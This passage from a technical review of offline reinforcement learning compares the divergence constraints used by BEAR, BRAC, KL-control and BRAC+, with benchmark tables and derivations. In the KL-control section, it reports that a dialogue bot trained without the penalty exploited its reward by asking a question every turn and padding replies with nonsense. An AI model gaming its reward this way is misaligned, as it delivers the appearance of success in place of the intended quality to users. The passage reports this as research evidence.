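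The results on random data fit the near-uniform argument. All actions are in the data, so an algorithm without a constraint can learn, and a constraint that keeps the policy close to random is harmful. Kumar described BEAR as close to the best algorithm on this data, TD3 without a constraint. The reviewer who had asked about MMD objected that BEAR was therefore not preferred in either extreme case, and that cloning was competitive on HalfCheetah and Ant even with medium data. The reply was that no other algorithm was competitive on all three kinds of data, and that most real datasets resemble the medium kind.

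However, BEAR was not always stable. The BEAR paper reported that returns sometimes declined in long training runs. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that BEAR was numerically unstable on some narrower datasets, with Q-values that departed from the returns achieved. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Penalty and Constraint Relaxation* (2022) aimed to fix performance degradation and catastrophic failures in BEAR and one other algorithm.

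### Replacing MMD with KL

BEAR and BCQ differ in their policy networks and number of Q-functions as well as their constraints, so comparing their performance cannot show which constraint is better. To find out, Kumar and colleagues varied one part of BEAR at a time.

One of these experiments varied the number of samples in the MMD estimate. Averaged over Hopper and Walker2d, returns were higher with 4 samples than with 10. The difference was not large, and they took it as mild support for their account of few-sample MMD. The bias described above could also explain it. That bias is proportional to 1/n, so changing the number of samples while the threshold stays fixed also changes how hard the constraint is to satisfy.

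The BEAR paper compares the two constraints on medium data by replacing the MMD with the KL divergence from the same kind of cloned policy. The KL version learned faster than the MMD version on HalfCheetah, but it failed badly on Hopper and Walker2d, where its Q-values tended to diverge.

Kumar and colleagues had expected the KL version to do worse because a distribution constraint is more conservative. But an excessively conservative penalty should hold the policy near the clone, keeping the Q-values stable and the returns close to those of imitation. The Q-values instead diverged, which suggests that the policy was choosing actions with unreliable values and that the constraint was too weak, at least for part of the training. The automatic adjustment of the multiplier may have caused this, since Kumar and colleagues report that it always gave an unstable solution with KL.

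"Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction" reports a second comparison, in which the multiplier for the KL version was tuned extensively by hand until training was stable. The KL version still did worse than the MMD version on Hopper and Walker2d, even though the MMD version was not well tuned. This is better evidence for MMD than the first comparison, because instability no longer explains the difference. However, it covers only two robots and one kind of dataset, and both versions relied on a cloned policy whose support was the entire action range.

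## BRAC: four divergences compared under equal tuning

Later in 2019, Wu and colleagues compared four divergence penalties within their own framework, BRAC (behaviour regularised actor-critic), using an equally large hyperparameter search for each. BRAC splits an offline algorithm into separate choices: which divergence to penalise, how to estimate it, where the penalty enters, how much weight it has, and how many Q-functions to train. An experimenter can then change one choice and keep the others fixed. The results went against BEAR's case for support constraints, although George Tucker of Google co-wrote both papers.

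BRAC can reproduce BEAR, BCQ and a third algorithm, KL-control.

### KL-control

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied KL-control to offline learning in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, and believed they were the first to do so. They trained chatbots from recorded conversations. The state was the conversation so far, and an action was the choice of the next word from a vocabulary of 20,000. The reward combined signs that the user was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment, long replies and laughter, with a bonus for asking questions. The dataset paired 14,232 user messages with responses from more than 40 dialogue models.

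The algorithm maximises

E[ Σ ( r/c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s) ) ]

where the sum runs over the steps of a conversation and p is a language model trained beforehand on dialogue. On average, the two log terms subtract the KL divergence of π from p at every step. The constant c plays the part of the penalty weight α, because dividing the rewards by c is equivalent to multiplying the penalty by c.

The model p replaces the behaviour policy β here, but it is trained on a large body of text rather than fitted to the small batch of conversations. Jaques and colleagues expected this to make it more reliable. The setting also suits the KL divergence unusually well, because a language model gives an explicit probability for each of the 20,000 words and the penalty therefore needs no Gaussian approximation.

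One version of KL-control also replaces the maximum over next actions in the critic's target with a soft maximum, log Σ p(a′|s′) exp(Q(s′, a′)), with Q in units of c. This is the α log Z from the first section, the value of the best policy under a KL penalty, and it reduces overestimation. For example, if ten equally probable actions all have a true value of 0, but five are overestimated by 1 and five are underestimated by 1, the ordinary maximum is 1 and the soft maximum is log((e + 1/e)/2), or 0.43.

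Ninety crowd workers then talked to the bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities, such as fluency and empathy. The three KL-control versions had average totals between 13.98 and 14.67. Two versions of Q-learning without the penalty scored 11.91 and 11.07, and a version of BCQ for discrete actions scored 10.58. Without the penalty, the bot learned to exploit the reward by asking a question in every turn and filling each reply to the maximum length, often with nonsense. Jaques and colleagues report in a footnote that the trained bots drew more positive reactions than the original language model but did not get better quality ratings. The experiment is good evidence that a KL penalty prevents this kind of reward exploitation, but it did not test MMD or the Wasserstein distance.

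### Three algorithms as settings of one framework

The table lists each algorithm's settings in the BRAC framework. The last column shows how each algorithm values the next action in the critic's target.

| Algorithm | Restriction on the policy | Where the penalty enters | Weight | Value of the next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR | MMD from a cloned policy | Policy's objective | Adjusted to meet a threshold | 0.75 of the lowest plus 0.25 of the highest of four Q-functions |
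| BCQ | Choice among slightly shifted samples from a generative model | Nowhere | None | The same mixture, with two Q-functions |
| KL-control | KL from a pre-trained model | Policy's objective and critic's targets | Fixed | Lowest of several estimates from one network with random units switched off |

BCQ fits the BRAC framework least naturally because it has no penalty. Wu and colleagues include it by setting α to zero and limiting the actor to policies of BCQ's form.

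### Value penalty and policy regularisation

As the first section explained, policy regularisation subtracts the divergence only in the policy's objective, while a value penalty subtracts it in the critic's targets as well. With a value penalty, the agent therefore maximises the return minus the divergence at every future step:

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( rₜ − α D(π(·|sₜ), β(·|sₜ)) ) ]

The sum starts at t = 0 in state s. In training, an estimate from samples replaces D. SAC is the special case of a value penalty in which that estimate is log π(a|s), so the penalty rewards randomness and does not depend on β.

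The two designs can disagree. Suppose the agent can go left or right, and β does each half the time. Going right leads to a state where β always takes an action worth 8. Going left leads to a state where one action has a Q-value of 10 and the others have 0, but β takes the high-value action only one time in a thousand. Neither move brings an immediate reward. With a KL penalty and α = 1, the policy π ∝ β · exp(Q/α) still takes the high-value action 96% of the time. The average Q-value in that state is 9.57, and the divergence is 6.43.

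Policy regularisation leaves the divergence out of the target, so going left is worth 0.99 × 9.57 = 9.47. Going right is worth 7.92, so the agent prefers left. Under a value penalty, going left is worth only 0.99 × (9.57 − 6.43) = 3.11, so the agent prefers right. That choice avoids a mistake if the 10 is an overestimate, but misses a better outcome if the 10 is correct.

### Two estimates from a clone and two from a discriminator

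Two of the four regularisers rely on a cloned policy, as described in the first section. The MMD regulariser uses samples from the clone and a Laplacian kernel, another similarity score that falls with distance. The primal KL regulariser uses the clone's density.

The other two use no clone. The dual form of KL is

KL(π, β) = max over h > 0 of E[ log h(a) ] − E[ h(b) ] + 1

with a drawn from π and b from β. The best h is the density ratio π/β. Substituting it turns the first term into the KL divergence and the second into 1, which cancels the constant. Wu and colleagues derive this from a general dual formula for f-divergences, the family of divergences that depend only on the ratio of two densities. A neural network, the discriminator, learns h. The logged actions can serve as the samples from β, one per state.

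The dual Wasserstein regulariser uses the second form of Wasserstein-1 from the first section, with a discriminator as the function g. To keep the slope of g at or below 1, training adds a gradient penalty with a coefficient of 5.0, a loss term that grows as the slope rises above 1. The discriminator was updated three times for each agent update, which worked better than updating it once.

Both dual estimates are too small unless the discriminator is optimal, which means that h is the density ratio for the KL divergence and g is the best function of slope at most 1 for Wasserstein-1. The penalty is therefore too weak when the discriminator's training lags behind the policy's. Later Wasserstein methods do not use a discriminator.

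Wu and colleagues also applied the gradient penalty to the dual KL, which changes what it measures. The three policies in the first section's example had KL divergences of 2.30, infinity and infinity from β. If the slope of h could not exceed 1, the dual formula would instead give 0.90, 1.00 and 0.01, which match the policies' Wasserstein-1 distances to two decimal places. The gradient penalty discourages steep slopes but does not forbid them, so the dual KL in the experiments probably lay somewhere between KL and Wasserstein-1. The comparison therefore covered fewer than four truly different divergences.

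### Tasks, datasets and tuning

The experiments used Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, the four main tasks from the BEAR paper. On each task, Wu and colleagues trained a SAC agent online until its return passed 4,000 on HalfCheetah or 1,000 on the others. They used this partly trained policy to collect five datasets of 1 million transitions each. One dataset came from the policy without added noise. The other four were made up of 40% transitions from the policy, 40% from a noisy version of it and 20% from uniformly random actions. Depending on the dataset, the noisy version either replaced 10% or 30% of the policy's actions with random ones, or added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.3.

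For every variant and task, they tried six learning rates for the policy, from 0.000003 to 0.001, and five regularisation strengths. They kept the combination with the highest average return over the task's five datasets, as measured in the simulator. Each divergence had its own range of weights:

| Regulariser | Weights α in the search |
|---|---|
| MMD | 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 |
| KL and dual KL | 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10 |
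| Wasserstein | 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 |

The search covered thresholds from 0.015 to 1.5 for BEAR and maximum shifts Φ from 0.005 to 0.5 for BCQ. Both ranges include the values the original papers recommend. Every agent trained for 500,000 steps, with five random seeds. The reported return averages the last ten evaluations, each of 20 episodes.

Before comparing divergences, Wu and colleagues simplified BEAR. A fixed regularisation weight did slightly but consistently better than BEAR's adaptive one. Two Q-functions did nearly as well as four, whereas a single one sometimes failed, for example on Walker2d. Taking the lower of two Q-values was slightly better than the weighted mixture, except on Hopper. All later variants kept these simplifications. They had been chosen with MMD as the regulariser, so if they favour any divergence, it is probably MMD.

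The evaluation may also have narrowed the differences. As in BEAR and BCQ, the trained agent sampled ten actions from its policy and executed the one with the highest Q-value. This selection makes the agent's actions less random in the test even when a KL penalty has kept its policy fairly random, which removes some of the disadvantage that a distribution constraint is supposed to impose.

### Results

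The table shows the average return over the five datasets for each divergence with a value penalty, calculated from the results in the paper's appendix. The last two columns give the average returns of BEAR and the partly trained policy that collected the data.

| Task | MMD | KL | Dual KL | Wasserstein | BEAR | Partly trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2684 | 2561 | 2411 | 2487 | 2015 | 1241 |
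| HalfCheetah | 6300 | 6169 | 6193 | 5987 | 5326 | 4206 |
| Hopper | 2036 | 2389 | 1908 | 1957 | 1476 | 1202 |
| Walker2d | 3090 | 3096 | 3147 | 2795 | 2536 | 1439 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that none of the divergences was consistently better or worse than the others. MMD had the highest return on Ant and HalfCheetah, KL on Hopper, and dual KL on Walker2d. Every variant clearly improved on the partly trained policy, and on three of the tasks most variants roughly doubled its return.

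The four divergences do not perform quite equally in BRAC's results. The Wasserstein distance leads on none of the four tasks and scores 5% to 18% below the best divergence. It also leads on none of the 20 individual datasets, where MMD leads on ten, primal KL on seven and dual KL on three. The cause could be the distance itself or the discriminator used to estimate it. The two KL results suggest that the estimation method matters a good deal. On Hopper, primal KL beats dual KL by 480, the widest gap between any two regularisers on any task, although both are nominally the same divergence.

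With policy regularisation, the averages are lower almost everywhere:

| Task | MMD | KL | Dual KL | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2412 | 2233 | 2152 | 2284 |
| HalfCheetah | 6168 | 6074 | 6035 | 5943 |
| Hopper | 1902 | 2040 | 1790 | 1983 |
| Walker2d | 2857 | 2860 | 2877 | 2689 |

The value penalty does better in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception is the Wasserstein distance on Hopper, where the value penalty scores 26 points lower. The gain is largest for KL, at 17% on Hopper and 15% on Ant. On HalfCheetah, it is below 3% for every divergence.

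On each of the four tasks, one divergence ranks first in both tables and another ranks last in both. Such agreement would rarely arise by chance, though some of the margins are tiny and both tables use the same datasets. The divergences may therefore perform differently depending on the task, with none best overall. *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets with Low Stochasticity* (2026) reports similar results for combinations of several f-divergences on Hopper and Walker2d. The best combination varied with the environment and the algorithm, and the paper describes a universally good form as unlikely.

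The advantage of the value penalty has held up less well. In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) tested it in ReBRAC, which penalises the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged action. ReBRAC has separate weights for the actor and the critic, whereas BRAC uses the same α for both. ReBRAC averaged 72.2 on D4RL, now the common benchmark of offline datasets. Without the critic's penalty it averaged 71.5, and with equal weights 71.6. Without the actor's penalty the average fell to 11.4, and the agent failed to learn most tasks.

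The critic's penalty helped most on D4RL's mazes, where removing it lowered the score from 75.3 to 72.2. On the simulated robots, removing it raised the score slightly, from 80.6 to 81.1. ReBRAC also uses deeper networks than BRAC and layer normalisation in its critic, and removing the normalisation nearly halved the overall score. A penalty on the critic may have less to correct when the critic is already more stable.

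In BRAC's other comparisons, the KL variant with a value penalty beat BCQ on all four tasks, for example by 3,096 to 1,959 on Walker2d, although a wider search over BCQ's settings might have narrowed the gap. The choice of task matters too. Results on HalfCheetah are weak evidence about which constraint is best, because an agent can do well there without any. Plain SAC, which has no regularisation towards the data, failed on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d but averaged 5,883 on HalfCheetah, more than BEAR or BCQ. On the four HalfCheetah datasets with noise, it even beat the Wasserstein variant, by 6,081 to 5,995.

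### BEAR's threshold and its tuning

Wu and colleagues found that BEAR did not work as designed. With the recommended threshold of 0.05, the weight on the MMD kept rising throughout training, meaning the constraint was "almost never satisfied". They concluded that BEAR was in effect a policy regularisation method with a large weight. This fits the calculation in the previous section, where bias in the MMD estimate would usually have put even a perfect copy of the behaviour policy over the threshold. If no policy can meet the threshold, the weight depends mainly on how long training has lasted and how fast it rises.

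BEAR also did worse than its own simplified version. The simplified version, which uses MMD, policy regularisation and a fixed weight, had an average return of 2,412 on Ant against BEAR's 2,015, and 6,168 on HalfCheetah against 5,326. On both tasks, this gain is larger than the gap between the best and worst divergences in the table for policy regularisation. Some of it may come from the number of Q-functions or the size of the networks, since BEAR kept its original settings for both. On Hopper, however, BEAR's average of 1,476 includes a zero for one dataset, on which its Q-values diverged until they overflowed. On the other four datasets BEAR averaged 1,845, slightly more than the simplified version's 1,794.

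In a footnote to the BRAC paper, Wu and colleagues warn that reusing settings tuned for MMD can make KL look worse than MMD, only because those settings do not suit KL. They say that their own early experiments could have led them to wrong conclusions in this way.

The reason is that the two quantities have different scales. Suppose β is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, and the policy shifts the mean to 0.3. The KL divergence is 0.5, while the MMD, with the Gaussian kernel of variance 20 from the previous section, is about 0.067. A weight of 30, in the middle of the range for MMD, gives a penalty of 2.0 with MMD and 15 with KL, which is more than seven times as large. That weight is also three times the largest that Wu and colleagues tried for KL.

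This warning does not fully explain BEAR's original ablation, in which Kumar and colleagues tuned the KL weight extensively by hand and still found KL worse than MMD. However, they describe tuning only the weight, whereas Wu and colleagues also searched over the policy's learning rate and found that it had a significant effect. The BRAC comparison is stronger evidence because it covers four tasks with five datasets each and gives every divergence the same number of tuning attempts. On Hopper and Walker2d, the two tasks in the hand-tuned ablation, KL did at least as well as MMD with either design.

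### Divergences designed for support matching

To test support matching more directly, Wu and colleagues also tried two divergences designed for it, the relaxed KL and the relaxed Wasserstein distance. Both come from *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019), a paper on image classifiers with the same first author as BRAC, Yifan Wu.

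The paper studies a classifier trained on labelled source data and applied to unlabelled target data. Suppose half the source images show cats and half show dogs, while three quarters of the target images show cats. A common technique trains the network until its internal representations of the two sets have the same distribution. The classifier then has to predict the same proportion of cats in both sets, so it gets at least a quarter of the target images wrong. The training only needs to place every target image in a region that source images also occupy, and the proportions there don't have to match.

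A relaxed divergence therefore tolerates differences in density up to a limit. Translated to policies, with a tolerance τ ≥ 0, it is zero whenever

π(a|s) / β(a|s) ≤ 1 + τ for every action a

and positive otherwise. The rule is asymmetric, since the policy may drop any action that β takes. A policy can always take a single action at no cost if β takes that action with probability at least 1/(1 + τ). This makes 1/(1 + τ) similar to the threshold ε in BEAR's definition of support. With ten equally frequent actions and τ = 9, every policy has a relaxed divergence of zero, so the near-uniform data from the previous section would cause no difficulty.

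The relaxed Wasserstein distance only requires moving the mass of π far enough that no action has more than 1 + τ times its probability under β, rather than until π matches β. In the dual form, the discriminator must be non-negative, and its average under β is multiplied by 1 + τ.

In the first section's example, β takes action 0 with probability 0.9 and action 1 with probability 0.1, and the Q-function wrongly gives the untested action 1.1 a value of 2. Under an ordinary Wasserstein-1 penalty, the agent did not settle on action 1, the best tested action, at any weight α. Relaxing the distance with τ = 9 removes the penalty for taking action 1 every time, while each unit of probability on action 1.1 adds a penalty of 0.1α. The agent then always takes action 1 if the weight is above 10, but still takes action 1.1 if it is below 10. The relaxed distance therefore still penalises short steps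 outside the data only lightly.

In offline reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues saw no clear benefit from relaxed divergences that would justify the extra complexity. They describe this as a brief trial and give no returns or tolerances for it, so it is much weaker evidence than the main comparison. Relaxed divergences did work well in their original setting. In an artificial test with balanced source data and 90% of the target data in one class, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues report 89% accuracy without matching, 59% with ordinary matching, and above 99% with every relaxed version once the tolerance was large enough.

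After BRAC, Levine and colleagues continued to recommend support constraints. The approximations they listed included the relaxed divergences and, for discrete actions, a simpler measure, the total probability that π gives to actions with β(a|s) ≤ ε. Researchers had used that measure for single-decision problems, but not yet for offline reinforcement learning.

### Why support may not have mattered here

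To explain their negative result, Wu and colleagues conjecture that even when the data come from a noisy policy or several policies, the noise produces more variety in the states than in the actions within any one state. A random push early in an episode changes the robot's position and speed, so it then passes through states that the undisturbed policy would not have reached. In a continuous problem, the robot almost never returns to exactly the same state to try a different action.

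If that is right, the behaviour policy in most states concentrates on a single narrow cluster of actions, so a support constraint and a distribution constraint permit nearly the same policies. They permit noticeably different policies only in states where a good action is rare but adequately represented in the data.

The composition of the datasets gives the conjecture partial support. Random actions make up 20% of the transitions in the noisy datasets, before counting those from the noisy version of the policy. But a one-legged robot that acts at random soon falls over, so most of these transitions show states that a competent policy seldom visits. In the states it does visit, the random actions come mainly from the noisy version. In the dataset where that version acts at random 30% of the time, about 15% of the actions in those states are random, assuming that the clean and noisy versions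 visit similar states. That share is not negligible, but on Ant the random actions are spread over eight joints, and few of them will be close to the best action for a given state.

Wu and colleagues did not measure the variety of actions per state, so their paper does not test the conjecture. They expected the distinction between support and distribution to matter more in small state spaces, where the agent meets the same state many times. They also mention contextual bandits, in which each episode consists of one decision. An action there cannot change later states, so any noise in the behaviour policy adds variety only to the actions.

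All 20 datasets come from only four partly trained SAC agents, with different kinds of noise added. The results are therefore strong evidence only about datasets of a million transitions collected by a mediocre policy with moderate noise. Wu and colleagues mention that, in preliminary observations on smaller datasets, they had trouble finding settings that worked consistently across random seeds.

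### Tuning without the true returns

Wu and colleagues chose among 30 combinations of settings by running the trained policies in the simulator. This tuning makes the comparison fair but unrealistic, because someone with only a fixed dataset cannot test policies this way. The tables therefore show how well each divergence can do when the best settings are known.

Choosing the highest of 30 noisy averages also tends to favour lucky runs, just as maximising over actions favours overestimated ones. Tarasov and colleagues guarded against this in ReBRAC's main results by tuning on four random seeds and reporting returns from ten new ones. The BRAC paper does not mention using separate seeds for its final results.

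Wu and colleagues found that Q-values were a poor substitute for real trials, even though the Q-function predicts the return. Across settings and seeds, the average Q-value at the end of training was a poor guide to the true return, even in runs where the Q-values had not diverged. The alternative is off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from the logged data, but it had seen limited success on complex continuous tasks. Wu and colleagues point out that tuning only requires ranking the policies correctly, which may be easier than estimating their returns accurately.

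Without reliable tuning, an algorithm's sensitivity to its settings may matter more than its best result. MMD and primal KL were about equally sensitive. The two dual regularisers were more sensitive, possibly because the discriminator and the policy train against each other. The value penalty was slightly more sensitive than policy regularisation, so its advantage in the tables might shrink or disappear if the settings were guessed.

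Tarasov and colleagues calculated ReBRAC's expected score when choosing settings at random from their search range, testing a given number of the resulting policies in the simulator and keeping the best. On D4RL's simulated robots, the expected score was 62.0 with one policy, 70.6 with two and 75.6 with ten. On its robot-hand tasks, it rose from 44.1 with one to 58.6 with ten. Testing ten policies instead of one thus raised the expected score by 22% on the simulated robots and 33% on the robot-hand tasks, which is more than most of the differences between divergences in BRAC.

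## BRAC+ and the D4RL benchmark: KL and MMD on data with several modes

The behaviour policy β probably had a single cluster of actions in most states of the BRAC datasets. If β has two or more separate clusters, called modes, which actions count as close to the data can depend on whether closeness is measured by the KL divergence, MMD or the Wasserstein distance. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) included mixtures of policies in their benchmark, *D4RL*.

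### D4RL's datasets

Most offline algorithms up to 2019 learned from data that other reinforcement learning agents had produced during or after training. On such data, Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines did about as well as more elaborate methods. Fu and colleagues created D4RL, which has 42 tasks in seven domains, to show differences in performance between algorithms and to provide data more like real logs.

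For the simulated robots Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d there are four main types of data:

- Random: 1 million transitions from a policy with random initial weights.
- Medium: 1 million transitions from a SAC agent whose training stopped early.
- Medium-replay: everything the agent stored on its way to the medium level, which is about 100,000 to 200,000 transitions.
- Medium-expert: 1 million transitions from a medium policy and 1 million from an expert.

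The first three datasets resemble those used in 2019. The fourth was new, and Fu and colleagues expected that staying close to β might fail when part of the data is poor.

The other domains differ more from the earlier tests. In the mazes, a planner directs a ball or a four-legged robot through waypoints towards changing goals. The controller tracks which waypoint it has reached, so its action depends on more than the current state, and the data can contain quite different actions for similar states. For a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom, the data for each task come from 25 human demonstrations, an expert, or an equal mixture of demonstrations and data from a policy that imitates them. The benchmark also includes traffic control, driving from camera images, and human demonstrations of a robot arm in a kitchen.

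D4RL reports normalised scores:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

Fu and colleagues also proposed a rule against tuning on the tasks used for testing. With the simulated robots, for example, researchers may tune on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but should then test on Hopper and Ant without changing the settings.

### BEAR and BRAC on D4RL

Fu and colleagues ran each algorithm's public code with its default settings for 500,000 training steps, using three seeds. The table gives each algorithm's average score within each domain. The last two columns show BRAC with policy regularisation and BRAC with a value penalty.

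| Domain | Tasks | Cloning | BEAR | BRAC, policy | BRAC, value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | 12 | 25.1 | 39.8 | 29.8 | 31.4 |
| Ball mazes | 3 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Ant mazes | 6 | 20.0 | 23.7 | 15.0 | 23.3 |
| Robot hand | 12 | 36.7 | 38.4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Kitchen | 3 | 38.4 | 20.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Traffic | 4 | 33.7 | 74.0 | 89.9 | 39.7 |
| Driving | 2 | 15.0 | −1.5 | 6.8 | 8.5 |

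All three algorithms failed on the larger ant mazes, where the only score above zero was BEAR's 8 on one medium maze. They also scored about zero when trained on human or mixed data to hammer, open a door or move a ball with the hand, and below zero when driving in a town. On the kitchen dataset that shows the whole task in order, all three scored 0, while plain cloning scored 33.8. The logged paths in the mazes and the town run through every corridor and lane several times, so missing data do not explain the failures there.

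Oddly, BRAC fails with the hand even on expert data. On the four expert datasets, BEAR averaged 108.8 and cloning 86.7, while both BRAC designs scored just below zero. A policy that stayed near the data would have scored about as well as cloning, so either the default penalty must have been too weak or the training must have been unstable.

On the simulated robots the averages by type of data are as follows:

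| Data | Cloning | BEAR | BRAC, policy | BRAC, value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 14.6 | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| Medium | 23.9 | 51.0 | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| Medium-replay | 20.5 | 30.5 | 15.2 | 16.4 |
| Medium-expert | 51.4 | 63.3 | 41.0 | 41.4 |

On medium data the three algorithms score nearly the same, as the 2019 results would suggest. Adding a million expert transitions does not improve BRAC's scores on HalfCheetah or Walker2d, and on Hopper the version with policy regularisation falls from 32.7 to 1.9. BEAR gains from the extra data on average, though not on Walker2d. This is not clear evidence for MMD, because Fu and colleagues do not name the divergence in their BRAC runs, and the BEAR and BRAC programs differ in many other ways.

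### The KL estimate in BRAC+

Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2021), in *BRAC+*, drew the opposite conclusion, that MMD is the wrong penalty for data with several modes and KL the right one. They start from a definition. An action is in distribution if β(a|s) exceeds a threshold ε, and a policy is in distribution if

E[ β(a|s) ] > ε, with a drawn from π

BRAC+ states that a limit on KL(π, β) guarantees a minimum average density of β at the actions π chooses, if the entropy of π, a measure of its randomness, is fixed at H. The KL divergence equals −H − E[log β(a|s)], so a limit of κ on it means that E[log β(a|s)] is at least −H − κ. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so E[β(a|s)] is at least exp(−H − κ). MMD offers no such guarantee, because its calculation doesn't use the density of β.

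The KL divergence is hard to compute in practice when β has several modes. BRAC+ models β with a conditional variational autoencoder, which draws a hidden code z from a standard normal distribution p(z) and decodes the state and the code into a Gaussian over actions, p(a|s, z). Different codes can lead to different modes, so the model can represent several modes where a single Gaussian cannot. But the density of an action is then an integral over all codes, and estimating the KL divergence from samples is noisy and slow.

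Zhang and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. The autoencoder also has an encoder, q(z|s, a), which guesses the codes that could have produced an action. The standard lower bound on log β(a|s) from such a model leads to

KL(π, β) ≤ E[ KL(π, p(·|s, z)) + KL(q(z|s, a), p(z)) ]

with a drawn from π and z from the encoder. Both terms on the right compare two Gaussians, for which there is an exact formula. The first measures how far the policy is from the mode that the code stands for, and the second is the price of singling out that code.

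The bound exceeds the true divergence by an amount that depends on the encoder's errors. Zhang and colleagues treat this excess as a constant that the choice of threshold can account for. It is not quite constant, because the action a comes from the learned policy, which changes during training, and the encoder may be least accurate on the unfamiliar actions that matter most. Overestimating the divergence is at least the more cautious error.

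### Q-values that rise under a constraint

Zhang and colleagues also argue that limiting the divergence does not by itself keep the Q-values from growing without end. Let ΔQ be the change in the Q-function after one round of training, in which the policy goes from π_old to π_new. Their theorem makes two assumptions. The old policy is never a local maximum of the expected Q-value, so the policy update can always find an improvement. And the Q-values of β's own actions rise enough on average:

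E[ ΔQ(s, b) ] > max |ΔQ| · √( KL(π_new, β)/2 ), with b drawn from β

Under these assumptions, the expected Q-value of the current policy increases in every round. By the first assumption, the policy update raises the average of the old Q-function. Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two averages can differ when the KL divergence is small, implies that the average of ΔQ under π_new is also positive. The total increase in expected Q-value is the sum of these two increases.

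This is the feedback loop from the first section, where raising one Q-value raises its neighbours, now with a constraint on the policy. The theorem does not prove divergence, however, because a quantity can rise forever and still approach a limit. The second assumption is also restrictive. An average of ΔQ cannot exceed its maximum, so the assumption cannot hold once the KL divergence reaches 2. (The proof uses Pinsker's inequality with a constant that is too small by a factor of 2 if ΔQ is positive for some actions and negative for others. With the correct constant, the assumption cannot hold once the divergence reaches 0.5.) Zhang and colleagues say that the assumption typically holds in states that are rare in the data, where the Q-function is steep.

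Their remedy is to make the Q-function less steep. BRAC+ adds to the critic's loss

λ E[ |∇Q(s, a)| · f(KL(π, β)) ], with a drawn from π

where ∇Q is the slope of the Q-function with respect to the action and f is a smooth increasing function. The further the policy has moved from β, the more strongly the critic flattens around the policy's actions, until moving further no longer pays. Zhang and colleagues call this a guarantee of convergence. What they show is that it creates a local maximum, which removes one assumption of the theorem but does not prove that the Q-values settle.

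The experiments support the gradient penalty better than the theorem does. Without it, the average Q-value diverged on three of six datasets, and on most of them the return began to fall after some training. On Hopper's medium-replay data, however, the version with MMD did better without the penalty, presumably because flattening the Q-function also removed correct generalisation.

### The ablation on six datasets

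The same six datasets served to compare KL with MMD inside BRAC+, with three seeds for each version:

| Dataset | Result |
|---|---|
| Hopper, random | About equal |
| Hopper, medium-replay | About equal |
| HalfCheetah, medium | KL slightly better |
| Walker2d, medium | KL slightly better |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | KL far better; MMD no better than cloning |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | KL far better; MMD no better than cloning |

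In the main results, BRAC+ with KL scored 79.2 and 102.4 on the two medium-expert datasets, compared with 35.8 and 6.4 for behaviour cloning. It averaged 55.6 over the 12 robot datasets, slightly more than CQL's 52.4. CQL, a leading method at the time, lowers the Q-values of actions outside the data instead of constraining the policy.

Zhang and colleagues attribute MMD's failure to the two modes of medium-expert data. The results mostly fit this explanation, since the large differences between KL and MMD appear only on data from two distinct policies. KL had no advantage on medium-replay data, which also come from many policies. But those policies changed gradually, so their actions may form one broad cluster instead of two.

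Tuning could account for part of the gap. BRAC+ limits the divergence to the smallest value the policy can reach plus an allowance. This allowance is 0.2 for medium-expert data, 3.0 for random and medium-replay data, and up to 7.0 for one medium dataset. Zhang and colleagues list no separate allowances for MMD. With the usual kernels, the squared MMD cannot exceed 2, so the larger allowances would not restrict it. Wu and colleagues had warned about this kind of comparison, in which one divergence runs with settings meant for another.

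BEAR also uses MMD, and in Fu and colleagues' tests it scored 53.4 on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data and 40.1 on Walker2d's, well above cloning on both. So MMD does not always fail on these datasets as it did in BRAC+.

### Two modes on a line

A small example illustrates the proposed explanation. Suppose actions are positions on a line, and β takes −1 half the time and +1 half the time, but never 0. A policy that could have two peaks would copy β exactly, so the distance between them would be zero by any measure. But the policies in BEAR, BRAC and BRAC+ have a single peak, so training must determine where that peak goes.

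The first five rows of the table compare β itself with a policy that always takes the given action. The last two rows replace β with a cloned policy and give the learned policy a standard deviation of 0.1, because the KL divergence of a single point from a continuous density is infinite. The two-peaked clone has peaks of the same width at −1 and +1.

| Measure | Policy at 0, unseen | Policy at +1, in the data |
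|---|---|---|
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 0.355 | 0.432 |
| Squared MMD, Laplacian kernel of width 1 | 0.832 | 0.432 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared Wasserstein-2 | 1 | 2 |
| KL, exact β | infinite | 0.69 |
| KL, two-peaked clone | 42.7 | 0.69 |
| KL, single Gaussian clone | 1.81 | 2.31 |

The squared Wasserstein-2 distance from action 0 to β is 1, because all the mass moves a distance of 1. From +1, half of the mass is already in place and the other half moves a distance of 2, so the squared distance is 4/2 = 2. Wasserstein-2 therefore penalises 0, which β never takes, less than +1, while Wasserstein-1 penalises both equally.

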